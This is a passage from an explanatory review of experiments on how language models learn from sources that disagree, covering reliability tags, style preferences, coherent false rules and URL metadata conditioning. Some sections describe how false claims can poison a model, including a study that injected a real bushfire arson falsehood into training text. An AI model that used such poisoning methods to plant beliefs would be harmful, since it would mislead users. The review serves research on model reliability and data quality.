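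At α = 95%, the tag affected the model's answers more than whether the definition was correct. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag wrongly identified one alias as Cleopatra, and a definition with the unreliable tag correctly identified another as Socrates, the model was more likely to answer "Cleopatra" for the first alias than "Socrates" for the second. This happened even though it had seen answers that contradicted the false definition and supported the true one. If pretraining works the same way, a model could keep repeating a rare mistake from a generally accurate encyclopedia even when other text corrects it.

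Real sources rarely differ as much as these two. The encyclopedia and the forum in the earlier example differed in accuracy by 30 points. In this experiment, an α of 65% would give the same difference, and the gap in uptake would be smaller than in the main result.

"Reliable" here means that a source agrees with the answers in the training text. If those answers repeated a conspiracy theory, a site promoting that theory would be the reliable source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings could poison models in this way. Adding text to a corpus supports the claims in that text, but it may also affect trust in other sources by changing which of them appear to be right.

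### Where the effect appears

The effect depends on what the model has already learned. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. That makes sense, because a model that has not learned where Socrates lived cannot detect that the answers about abc contradict the definition. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and in the larger GPT-Neo models. On a harder set of questions about films, books and other works, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it.

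Results for T5-3B, which has a different architecture, are less convincing than the paper's main text suggests. On the questions about creative works, there was no visible difference between the tags in either stage of the two-stage experiment. When the researchers trained the model on all the data at once, a gap seemed to appear, but accuracy was falling at the time.

The effect also depended on word order. In the naming test, it appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. A model trained on "Cleopatra xyz" learns to produce the alias from the name, but the test question requires the reverse. Models trained on "A is B" often do not learn "B is A", a failure other researchers have called the reversal curse. When the tag came last, after the alias and name, the effect disappeared from the naming test and was weaker on questions about the person's life. A web address at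 the top of a page might therefore influence a model more than a credit line at the bottom, though the experiment did not use either.

The effect also appears without pretraining on ordinary language. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on definitions of aliases for the numbers 0 to 99, along with questions about whether an alias's number was in a list of eight. Over 50 runs, the effect was weak but clearly statistically significant. It depended on how much direct evidence the model had. The definitions helped when there were 12 training questions per alias, but with more questions the model could easily reach 99% accuracy, and the definitions stopped making a difference in either training stage. If this carries over to larger models, a source's record should matter most on subjects that few other documents cover.

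The researchers also found the effect in an image model that read grids of handwritten digits, with a pattern of pixels as the tag. The model treated the two patterns differently only when there were at least about 50 aliases, and the difference grew with more aliases. So the effect does not depend on language, or on the transformer architecture that language models use.

Another variation separates uptake from the use of a source in the prompt by putting each definition directly before its question, in the same document. The model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and ignore the others, including for aliases it had never seen. In this setup the model was reading the tag as it answered. The test question in the main experiment contains no tag, so any difference between reliable and unreliable definitions must come from how the model stored or retrieved them.

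### Why the tag changes what the model learns

Krasheninnikov and colleagues still had no settled explanation when they summarised the work in July 2024. One hypothesis concerns gradients. A gradient lists how the loss on a text would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Let $g_d$ be the gradient for a definition and $g_q$ the gradient for a question about the same alias. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the definition changes the loss on the question to approximately

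$$L_q - \eta\,(g_d \cdot g_q)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without answering the question any better. According to the gradient alignment hypothesis, stage 1 brings the model to a point where the gradients for reliable definitions align better with the gradients for their questions.

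The researchers trained models on stage 1 only and then computed gradients for stage 2 definitions and questions that the models had not yet seen. They averaged the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions agree, over *n* people and *k* questions per person:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\left(g_{\text{definition } i},\; g_{\text{question } i,j}\right)$$

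The cosine similarity between the gradients was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. The squared distance between the gradients showed no difference, or possibly one in the opposite direction, probably because the reliable definitions also had longer gradients. For example, two gradients of length 1 with a cosine of 0.1 have a squared distance of 1.8. If both double in length and the cosine rises to 0.2, the squared distance grows to 6.4, even though the gradients are better aligned. Uptake depends on the dot product of the gradients, so the distance result is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

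A larger problem is that gradient alignment comes close to restating the effect. If a training step on a definition improves the model's answers, the gradients for the definition and its questions must be at least roughly aligned. This doesn't explain why stage 1 aligns them more for one tag than for the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point to earlier theoretical work showing that training on small random batches favours parameters for which different batches have similar gradients. Aligning a true definition with its questions is harmless, but aligning a false one would make the model's answers worse, so this tendency would mostly increase alignment for the reliable tag.

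The tendency should weaken as batches grow, and the effect did weaken, practically disappearing when a batch held nearly all the training data. But accuracy also fell for every group, so large batches may just have made the model learn less of everything. In a smaller model, the trend also showed signs of reversing at the smallest batch size, 32. The experiments support alignment as part of the mechanism, but they do not establish that small batches cause it.

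The other main hypothesis, selective retrieval, is that the difference arises when the model answers questions. In stage 1, the model stores definitions from the two sources slightly differently and learns that only the reliable ones help it answer questions. In stage 2, it stores each source's new definitions much as it stored that source's earlier ones, and when it answers a question, it retrieves mainly from where the reliable ones are stored.

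If the model checks the source when it answers, its activations should contain information about which tag an alias had. The researchers tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a model's activations. With the standard order of tag, alias and name, the probes could not identify which tag had introduced an alias, or even whether the alias had a definition. When the alias came before the tag, the probes succeeded, probably because a model that reads the alias first has to predict the tag from it and so learns the association from alias to tag. The effect on uptake occurs with both orders, so it does not seem to need a record of the tag that a linear probe can find.

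Such a probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. Still, probes can recover other facts about how a model learned an alias. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on six sets of aliases, one after another. Their probes distinguished aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy. After extra training, a model's own answers identified which of two training stages an alias came from with about 80% accuracy. They did not repeat the experiment with source tags, and they do not claim that models normally use this information.

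The failed probes may not rule out every version of selective retrieval. The model might search only where it stores reliable definitions and retrieve noise when nothing is there. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider this plausible, but it is unclear why a probe couldn't then distinguish noise from a definition.

A simpler explanation is that the model learns in stage 1 that one tag means "is" and the other "is not", but the researchers point out that this alone would not explain why it learns differently from the two kinds of statement. They also trained a model only on stage 2, with the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The naming test showed that it had learned more from the "is" statements, but questions about attributes, such as the country where a person lived, did not. The random tags made a difference on both after stage 1.

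### Replications and natural text

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) found a similar preference at about the same time in *Taken out of context*. They trained models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, such as one that answers every question in German. When the descriptions came from two sources, the models learned to favour the more reliable one when recalling what a chatbot does. The team did not show that a model would also act on the more reliable source's description, for instance by replying in German.

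One interpretation of all these results is that the model infers the source's honesty because that best explains the answers in stage 1. Models can make some inferences of this kind, but not dependably. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots and then showed it example replies. The model became more likely to name the German-speaking chatbot after seeing replies in German. But after seeing replies made up mostly of words that begin with vowels, it became less likely to name the chatbot that talks that way. They did not test sources of differing reliability.

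Krasheninnikov and colleagues wrote in 2024 that demonstrating implicit meta-learning in natural pretraining text was important future work, but no one appears to have published such a demonstration. Experiments in which labels on web documents protect useful knowledge from junk are closer to real pretraining. However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that in one of them, "useful" depends on how often documents cover a subject, not on whether they agree with other text.

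In the nearest test with realistic documents, Slocum and colleagues had this hypothesis in mind when they varied how credible the people and institutions in their false documents looked. As described earlier, this made almost no difference to what the model adopted. Their experiment differs from the one with tags in two ways that might matter. The model had to bring any knowledge of the institutions' reliability from pretraining, because the new documents contained no track record to learn from. Each false claim was also supported by 40,000 documents, whereas each alias had a single definition that the model read ten times. Slocum and colleagues found that models typically began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so at 40,000 a small advantage for credible sources could easily have gone unnoticed.

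## What models learn from text that contradicts itself without naming its sources

Few documents in a real corpus start with a tag for their source. When two anonymous texts disagree, a model can still go by their style, how common each claim is, and how well each claim fits the rest of the corpus.

### Guessing what kind of writer is speaking

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that a model can learn to recognise truthful writers as a group. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, write in similar styles and agree on many facts. A model that groups such sources into one "persona" can recognise it from a short passage and predict what that kind of writer would claim, even if it has never read that particular writer on the subject. According to this persona hypothesis, the method works only if truthful writers share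 some recognisable feature.

Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a model picks up a persona from a question. They gave Alpaca, an early assistant model, questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to invite popular misconceptions. They trained linear probes on the model's activations at the end of each question, before it began answering, to predict whether the answer would be true. The best probe had an F1 score, a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, of about 65%, which is better than chance but far from reliable. The probe could only have used something about the question, which Joshi and colleagues think was probably its style or a false assumption in it.

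They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The share of true answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced it to 10% and 7%, respectively. The training questions had no facts in common with the test questions, so the model must have learned something more general. However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could improve a lot just by contradicting the question. On a different set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

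The third experiment tests the role of the training data more directly. Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations by invented agents. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, so the same operator applied to 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1. In one corpus, two agents were mostly right about all four operators and a third was mostly wrong. In another, each of the three was right about only two operators, and these pairs had little overlap. Both corpora also included four other agents who never used the fourth operator, and the researchers tested what the models would predict when these agents used it.

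With the first corpus, the model predicted true answers for the agent who had been truthful on the other three operators and false answers for the agent who had been wrong on them. The second corpus produced no clear pattern, and the model even gave mostly false answers for the most truthful agent, because the most similar agent in training was wrong about the fourth operator. The model generalised reliability from one subject to another only when the same training agents were reliable on all of them. A real forum may be excellent on car repair and poor on nutrition, and a model that generalised from one to the other would make mistakes.

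Each equation did begin with its agent's name, so this experiment tests how a model groups sources, not whether it can recognise them by style. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, removed both names and style. Their training sequences contained two facts, either both correct or both random. If a fraction ρ of the sequences is correct, a model that can tell from the first fact which kind it is reading lowers its loss on the second by up to

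$$-\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

This is 0.69 when half the sequences are correct and 0.06 when 99% are. Even at 99%, models began to separate true sequences from false ones, but only after about 7,500 training batches. They had memorised the facts within the first 1,000. Llama 3 8B, which was trained on ordinary text, is also sensitive to whether the preceding sentences are true. The probability it gave to the correct ending of a sentence was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

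It is less clear that falsehoods cluster in natural text. Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same news article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report on two cancelled concerts would count as containing two falsehoods. In the training experiments, as in those with invented tags, "true" only means agreeing with the rest of the training text.

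A model also doesn't necessarily learn a single, general distinction between true and false. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of statement worked well on most others but failed on sycophantic lies. Post-training made the model's internal representation of those lies even less like that of other falsehoods.

### Formal and careless writing

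In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether style decides which of two conflicting claims a model favors. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting versions of their birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. Five passages in one style gave the first version, and five in another style gave the second. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all the passages, then compared the probabilities it assigned to short statements of the conflicting facts. The preference score is the percentage of cases in which the first style's version was more probable, so 50% means no preference.

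| Styles compared | Preference score for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

The results behind these averages vary a lot. Newspaper style beat novel style in 80% of cases for birth dates but only 55% for employers. Among the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size, reaching 77% at 6.9 billion parameters. Two Chinese models, tested in Chinese, had weaker preferences in the same direction.

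When Li and colleagues wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, Llama 2 still favored the newspaper version 64.8% of the time. A learner that only counted claims would have followed the style of the question, as in the earlier calculation with forum-style prompts. It would have had no overall preference for either version, because each appeared equally often.

One possible explanation is that formal text is easier to learn from. Llama 2 learned faster from newspaper and scientific styles even when nothing contradicted them. Li and colleagues propose instead that models learn in pretraining which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus, and then favour those kinds.

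To test this, they put the names of invented newspapers at the start of the biographies. For some people, they added ten biographies in a neutral style and varied how many of these supported each group of newspapers. For other people, the model saw only the two conflicting versions. When the support was evenly split, the model had almost no preference between the two groups. As more of the neutral biographies supported one group, the model increasingly favoured that group's claims about the other people too. This is close to the result with invented tags, but here a source's record came from its agreement with other documents, without any question-answer pairs.

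The same method changed the preference for style. The preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when neutral biographies supported each equally, and reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels. So agreement with other text can create or remove a preference for a style. Li and colleagues did not run the experiment in pretraining, so it is unproven that the original preference arose this way. If it did, a model would be more likely to believe a misinformation site written like a newspaper because real newspapers are usually accurate.

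### How far frequency goes

When style offers no clue to which statements are true, models give the false answer more often as the share of false statements in the text grows. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models on true and false versions of well-known facts, such as whether the capital of France is Paris or Marseille, written in styles from social media to academic prose. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the statements were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were.

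The rates of false answers can make the models look more resistant to the false claims than they were, because typically 25–35% of their answers matched neither version. If we exclude those answers, assuming they are 30% of the total, the false answer makes up roughly 10% of the rest in the first case, 43% in the second and at least 79% in the third. These figures are close to the training proportions, even though the models had learned the correct facts in their original pretraining. Repetition also matters within a prompt. Schuster and colleagues could reverse a model's source preference by repeating the less credible source's claim.

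### The same problem solved correctly and incorrectly

A drawback of using real facts is that a model may already have learned them. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) avoids this by training models from scratch on mathematics. The main corpus has 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that only matched frequencies would favor neither solution, so any preference for the correct one must come from something other than frequency.

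Krestnikov made the errors in two ways. In one problem, the model has to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the random version, an arbitrary error might give 2x + 11, and the next problem would contain an unrelated error. In the coherent version, every problem of the same type follows one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. That rule turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5, so the final answer is 2x + 5.

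The main measure is the correct answer's share of the probability, compared with every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

Half of the solutions in the corpus are correct, so a model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50%, however many different wrong answers there are. Pair accuracy, the more common test, measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to one wrong answer.

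Pair accuracy can make indifference between correct and wrong answers look like a strong preference for correct ones. If the correct answer to a problem appears half the time in the training text and five wrong answers split the rest equally, a model that matches those frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 10%. The correct answer therefore wins every pairwise comparison. The table compares this hypothetical case with Krestnikov's results for a model with 86 million parameters.

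| Measure | Frequency matcher, five possible errors | 86-million-parameter model, random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share against all possible errors | 50% | 59.0% |
| Share against one error | 83% | 77.6% |
| Pair accuracy | 100% | 87.4% |

The model's real advantage over frequency matching is 9 points, although its pair accuracy is 37 points above 50%. The share was almost the same, 59.4%, on a second corpus in which each problem appears either correctly or incorrectly solved. In newer models with up to 3 billion parameters, it was around 55–57%. The smallest models scored far below 50% on the main corpus, but they had not learned the mathematics well enough for the measure to reveal a preference.

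The correct answer had no advantage over the coherent false rule. Its share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across the four model sizes. The false answers were slightly shorter, which raised their probability, so these shares don't show that the models preferred the false rule. When the correct and false answers were the same length, the share was closer to 50%. A consistent error did about as well in ordinary prose, when Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme.

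Once the coherent false rule was more common than the correct one, models clearly favored it. In the smallest model, the false answer was more probable in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Pair accuracy is a fair test here because each problem has only one false answer. Random errors had less effect. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer a 36% share, compared with the 20% that frequency predicts.

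In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov attributed the preference for correct answers to compression. A model can learn one set of rules that generates all the correct answers, but it has to memorise random errors one by one, so the correct answers are easier to learn. On this view, the preference should grow as the false system becomes more complicated. When Krestnikov mixed up to ten false rules at random, pair accuracy rose to 90%, but the correct answer's share of the probability fell from 47.9% with one rule to 38.7% with ten. Pair accuracy rose only because the wrong answers split the rest of the probability between them. In the current version, Krestnikov withdraws the claim that preference grows with complexity and treats compression as a motivation for the work, not as a mechanism it measured.

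The remaining evidence points to the predictability of the errors. In a multiplication task, Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and changed how the corpus chose among them. In a 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer's share was 54.9% when the choice was random. It fell to 43.4% when the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, a pattern the model could learn. The model may have moved towards the false system or just become less confident, since the correct answer was still nearly twice as probable as the specific error in the corpus. Contrary to the main finding, correct answers did have an advantage over one false rule that was constructed differently. It is not known which properties of a rule make the difference.

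### Two answers stored in one model

A model that has learned two conflicting claims can keep both. In Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, probes recovered the true answer with at least 92% accuracy and the false one with at least 79%, whichever agent's name came first. This suggests the model computes both answers and then selects one.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for where in a model the selection happens. They trained four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had a second biography that gave a different university or employer. They also trained comparison models without the second biographies, then decoded each model's prediction at every layer, one of the successive stages through which a model processes text. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the predictions of both versions became steadily more certain up to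 about layer 40. After that, the comparison model's predictions became more certain still, while those of the model trained on conflicting biographies became less certain. The other three models had the same pattern. Churina and colleagues also found that false answers gained their advantage mainly in the late layers.

Attention heads carry information from one part of the text to another. Pham and colleagues could often switch the model's answer by strengthening the 30 heads that contributed most to the alternative. This worked in 84–99% of cases for invented people, but in only 48–78% for real-world facts from *DYNAMICQA* (2024), a dataset that includes disputed and changing facts. They found no common group of heads that resolves conflicts in general. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve each claim and the stronger signal determines the answer.

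If that is right, no general mechanism compares the sources when the model answers, so a source's reliability would mostly have to affect how strongly the model stores a claim. This would fit the earlier experiments, in which linear probes failed to find source tags. But Pham and colleagues examined only attention heads, and their conflicting biographies did not differ in reliability.

### When false claims support one another

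Suppose ten documents answer a question, and four of them are right. If the other six give six different wrong answers, a model that matches the frequencies in its training data assigns 40% probability to the right answer and 10% to each wrong one. If all six give the same wrong answer, the model assigns that answer 60%. The number of false documents is the same, but a user who sees only the most probable answer gets the right one in the first case and a wrong one in the second. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models solved 53% of problems after training with random errors, but only 36% after training with coherent ones.

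Formal style could sway a model when the texts on each side of a dispute are evenly balanced, but Li and colleagues did not test how large a majority it can outweigh. Judging sources by how well they agree with each other may not help much, since that method can accept a mistake that many sources share, such as a false story published across a network of websites.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested a false story that had circulated on Facebook. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, posts reported more than 180 arson arrests in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 of them had been charged over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages containing the false version, which made up under 2% of the training text, and then asked it for summaries and public briefings about the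 fires. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Results for the false version varied widely between training runs, from 2 to 8 out of 12 answers.

Models also kept generating claims of arson arrests after they stopped generating the inflated number, the story's most checkable detail. The misleading wording had this effect even when the training text gave the correct figure of 24, so a filter that looked only for the false number would have missed that text.

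Models may favour a coherent falsehood less when the training text connects it to other knowledge. In one variant of the mathematics experiment, Krestnikov added checks from other areas of mathematics to problems that followed a false rule. The models then favoured the correct answer in 60–71% of pairs, compared with 47–51% without the checks, though Krestnikov did not measure the share in this variant. For a claim about MSG, the equivalent would be text that connects the claim to something the forum's posters do not discuss, such as the results of blinded trials.

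## Training with web addresses attached to each document

Developers can put the source of each document at the top of its text so that the model doesn't have to infer who wrote it. This takes almost no extra work, because most pretraining text comes from web crawls that record each page's address. Developers usually discard the address, but several groups have tested the effect of keeping it.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that without a web address as a label, a few Reddit-like sentences can lead a model to predict Reddit text. With a label, the model doesn't have to guess the source, so it can more easily learn what each source tends to say. But people rarely put a web address before their questions, so labels affect which sources the model trusts in practice only if they also change how it answers without one.

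### Useful text and junk

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much a label helps a model memorise facts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They could count the information in bits because they drew the facts at random from fixed lists. A university drawn from a list of 300 contains 8.2 bits, and a whole biography contains about 48, not counting the name. Models that saw each biography 100 times stored about one bit per parameter.

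The next experiment added junk to the training text. Biographies of the original people made up one eighth of the text, and the rest described people from a pool of 100 million others, so large that each appeared a few times at most. The models still saw each of the original people 100 times, but stored as little as a twentieth of the information about them that they had stored without junk. When every biography of an original person began with a special token, the models stored about half. With 300 viewings and the token, they stored as much as they had from 100 viewings without junk, but only a third of that when the token was left out.

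Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting Wikipedia's address in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can detect which sites are rich in high-quality knowledge. However, the junk was no less accurate than the useful text, since both consisted of random facts about invented people. Remembering the people in the useful text lowered the training loss later because they appeared repeatedly, while remembering a junk person hardly ever did.

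Two other results fit this explanation. Filling the seven eighths with text about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm. Tagging the junk instead of the useful text also worked, so the token didn't have to mark text as useful. A model that learned this way would give priority to any source whose claims keep recurring, whether or not they are true.

### Addresses on real web pages

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried labels on real web text. Their method is called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90% of training, every document starts with a line giving its website's address. For the last 10%, the cooldown, documents have no addresses. The training loss excludes the address line, so the model learns to use addresses without learning to produce them. In early tests, including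 the address tokens in the loss slightly hurt results.

The cooldown was essential. A model that saw addresses throughout training averaged only 50.3% on ten standard tests given without addresses, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training and 56.7% for MeCo. These models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo used 33% less data.

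Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, and the gains were uneven. Scores rose by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but fell by a point on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. On TruthfulQA, the set of popular misconceptions, they rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. Most of that gain may come from learning more per token rather than from ignoring unreliable sites, since the ordinary model scored 37.8% after 240 billion tokens.

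The researchers also put a web address in front of the test questions. This table shows the percentage of questions the MeCo model answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt. 4chan is the anonymous forum mentioned earlier, Fact Monster is a trivia site, and the two ARC tests consist of school science questions.

| Address before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
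|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 | 69.6 | 43.2 |
| 4chan | 53.6 | 47.8 | 66.7 | 41.1 |
| Fact Monster | 60.9 | 52.4 | 70.7 | 45.7 |

The 7.3-point gap on CommonsenseQA looks like a difference in trust, but it would be a mistake to read it that way.

4chan's address lowered the model's score by only 1.1 points compared with no address, so nearly all of the gap exists because Fact Monster's address raised the score. A trivia site is full of short factual questions followed by answers, much like the test. A learner that only counted claims would improve in the same way, because the address increases the weight on such pages.

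Invented addresses also helped. Gao and colleagues made one up for each test, such as "factquizmaster" for OpenBookQA. With worked examples in the prompt, adding these addresses raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7% to 57.2% and barely changed the ordinary model's. An invented site has no record of being right, so the model can only have used the words in its name.

### Grouping or reputation

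Another version of MeCo replaced each address with a random string, so that every page from Wikipedia began with the same meaningless code. The average stayed at 56.7%, so the model seems to benefit from being shown which documents belong together rather than from what the name "Wikipedia" suggests. It can learn about a group with a random code only from the documents themselves.

This is compatible with the model learning a source's reputation during training. The invented reliability tags described earlier were also random strings, and models still absorbed more from the reliable source. Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may learn which groups are useful and in effect upweight them, or it may simply organise the corpus better without learning which groups are useful.

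Labels such as "technology leader biography", which another model wrote after reading each document, worked almost as well as addresses, with an average of 56.6%. Such a label describes a document's subject and gives no direct information about who published it, so at least some of the benefit of labels does not require a record for each publisher.

### Which labels help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared addresses with other labels. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web text, and mixed labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training instead of a cooldown. With full addresses, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Labels for quality, topic or format gave no clear benefit, and adding a quality score to the address cancelled the address's benefit. Their run of MeCo did no better than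 ordinary training, possibly because they used different data, models and test software.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that the quality and topic labels had been too coarse. The original quality score had only three values: 3, 4 and 5. When they kept another digit, so that scores ran from 25 to 50, the label did help. Topics also helped when a language model wrote them freely instead of choosing from a fixed list. The table gives average scores on nine tests.

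| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6% |
| Fine quality score | 47.3% |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7% |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3% |
| The same five new tokens every time | 47.1% |

The quality score is a classifier's estimate of how educational a page is, so even the fine version does not directly measure accuracy. Three levels of quality gave no benefit, which is odd if models learn selectively from pages based on the score. The result in the last row is even odder. Those five tokens were identical for every document, so they contained no information about it, yet they produced nearly half of the gain from addresses. The model's attention to them differed between good and bad documents, which suggests that it had learned to detect something about quality from the text alone.

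Besides naming the publisher, a web address often summarises the page in the part after the site's name. In *Beyond URLs*, training with the whole address gave an average of 47.7%, compared with 47.2% for the site's name alone and 46.9% for the rest of the address. Training with addresses also made it easier for probes to identify a document's author and educational quality from the model's activations. A model would need this kind of information to treat sources differently, but it may not use it to choose between claims.

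A respectable address does not guarantee a correct answer, either. To strengthen a label's influence, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* uses the formula

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{no label}} + \gamma\,(s_{\text{label}} - s_{\text{no label}})$$

where *s* is the score the model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities, and a *γ* above 1 exaggerates the label's effect. With the address of Medical Xpress, a health news site, the model continued "Paris is known for" with a list of medical discoveries that included HIV, insulin and X-rays. Researchers in Paris did discover HIV, but insulin was discovered in Toronto and X-rays in Würzburg. With Reddit's address, the model wrote about food, fashion and nightlife. This is one example from a small model, but in it the address changed the subject and the tone without making the claims reliable.

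### When labels make a model worse

If every training document starts with its source, a model has less need to learn to recognise the source from the text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* Their grammars have five levels, each with two alternative sets of rules, which makes 32 combinations. Half of the training sentences had a label listing the sets of rules used to produce them, at one, three or all five levels. They then gave the models the beginnings of unlabelled sentences and counted how often the models completed them grammatically.

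| Levels in the label | First 5 tokens given | First 10 tokens given | First 25 tokens given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

After five tokens, probes identified the grammar at only about chance level in the models trained with three or five levels of labels. With more text, these models caught up with the model trained without labels, and some did better. The average loss on unlabelled text was about the same for all the models, so a developer who checked only the loss would have missed the problem.

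Results on real text are similar but weaker. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, training with addresses raised the average from 46.7% to 47.8% when the prompt contained five worked examples, but only to 46.9% when it contained none. Even if addresses taught a model how medical sites and forums differ, a question about MSG without examples might not give it enough text to apply that knowledge.

### Training a model to cite its sources

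A model could also use a source's record if it could identify which source a claim came from. MeCo is not designed for this, because it doesn't train the model to produce addresses. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a model to cite the document its answer came from. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 documents containing facts about invented people. Each document had an identifier made from pieces of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They then used half of the documents to train the model to answer questions with a citation, and tested it on the other half.

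How well the model cited documents depended heavily on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model cited poorly. Khalifa and colleagues think this is because the model linked the identifier to the document as a whole and not to each fact. When it appeared after every sentence, the model's first choice of document was right for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. Repeating the identifier increased the number of tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A method with less overhead kept a single identifier at the end and taught the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

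In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended this to Wikipedia, ordinary web pages and scientific papers, using titles as identifiers. Adding a title to the end of each document again worked poorly, especially when a question required the model to paraphrase or combine facts. They therefore generated extra training text that included questions about what a named document contains on a subject and questions about which document supports a given answer. This raised the precision of the model's citations by up to 30.2 percentage points, and the results were still improving when the extra text reached 16 times the size of the original corpus.

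Neither experiment tested whether models prefer better sources. In the corpus of invented people, each fact appears in only one document, so the model never has to choose between sources. Huang and colleagues score citations by whether they match or support the answer. A model that repeated a forum's mistake about MSG and correctly cited the forum would get full credit for the citation.

### Sources that disagree

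Source labels have since been used to train large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model with 11 billion active parameters, describes labels that give each document's content type, language, domain and source. Unlike MeCo, the method at first trains the model to predict the label as well as the text. Because nothing precedes the label, the model can predict it best by learning how often each label occurs. This step therefore teaches the model the proportions of the data mixture, not which sources are accurate.

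*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) comes closest to a test with conflicting answers. It compares models trained on news articles with and without a label giving the web address, country and continent, using questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. Every prompt named the country, and the paper reports how often a model's preferred answer switched correctly when the country changed. Training with labels raised this rate from 6.04% to 7.78% in models with 1 billion parameters, and from 21.36% to 24.13% in models with 3 billion. Labels can therefore help a model keep competing answers separate, although model size had a much larger effect.

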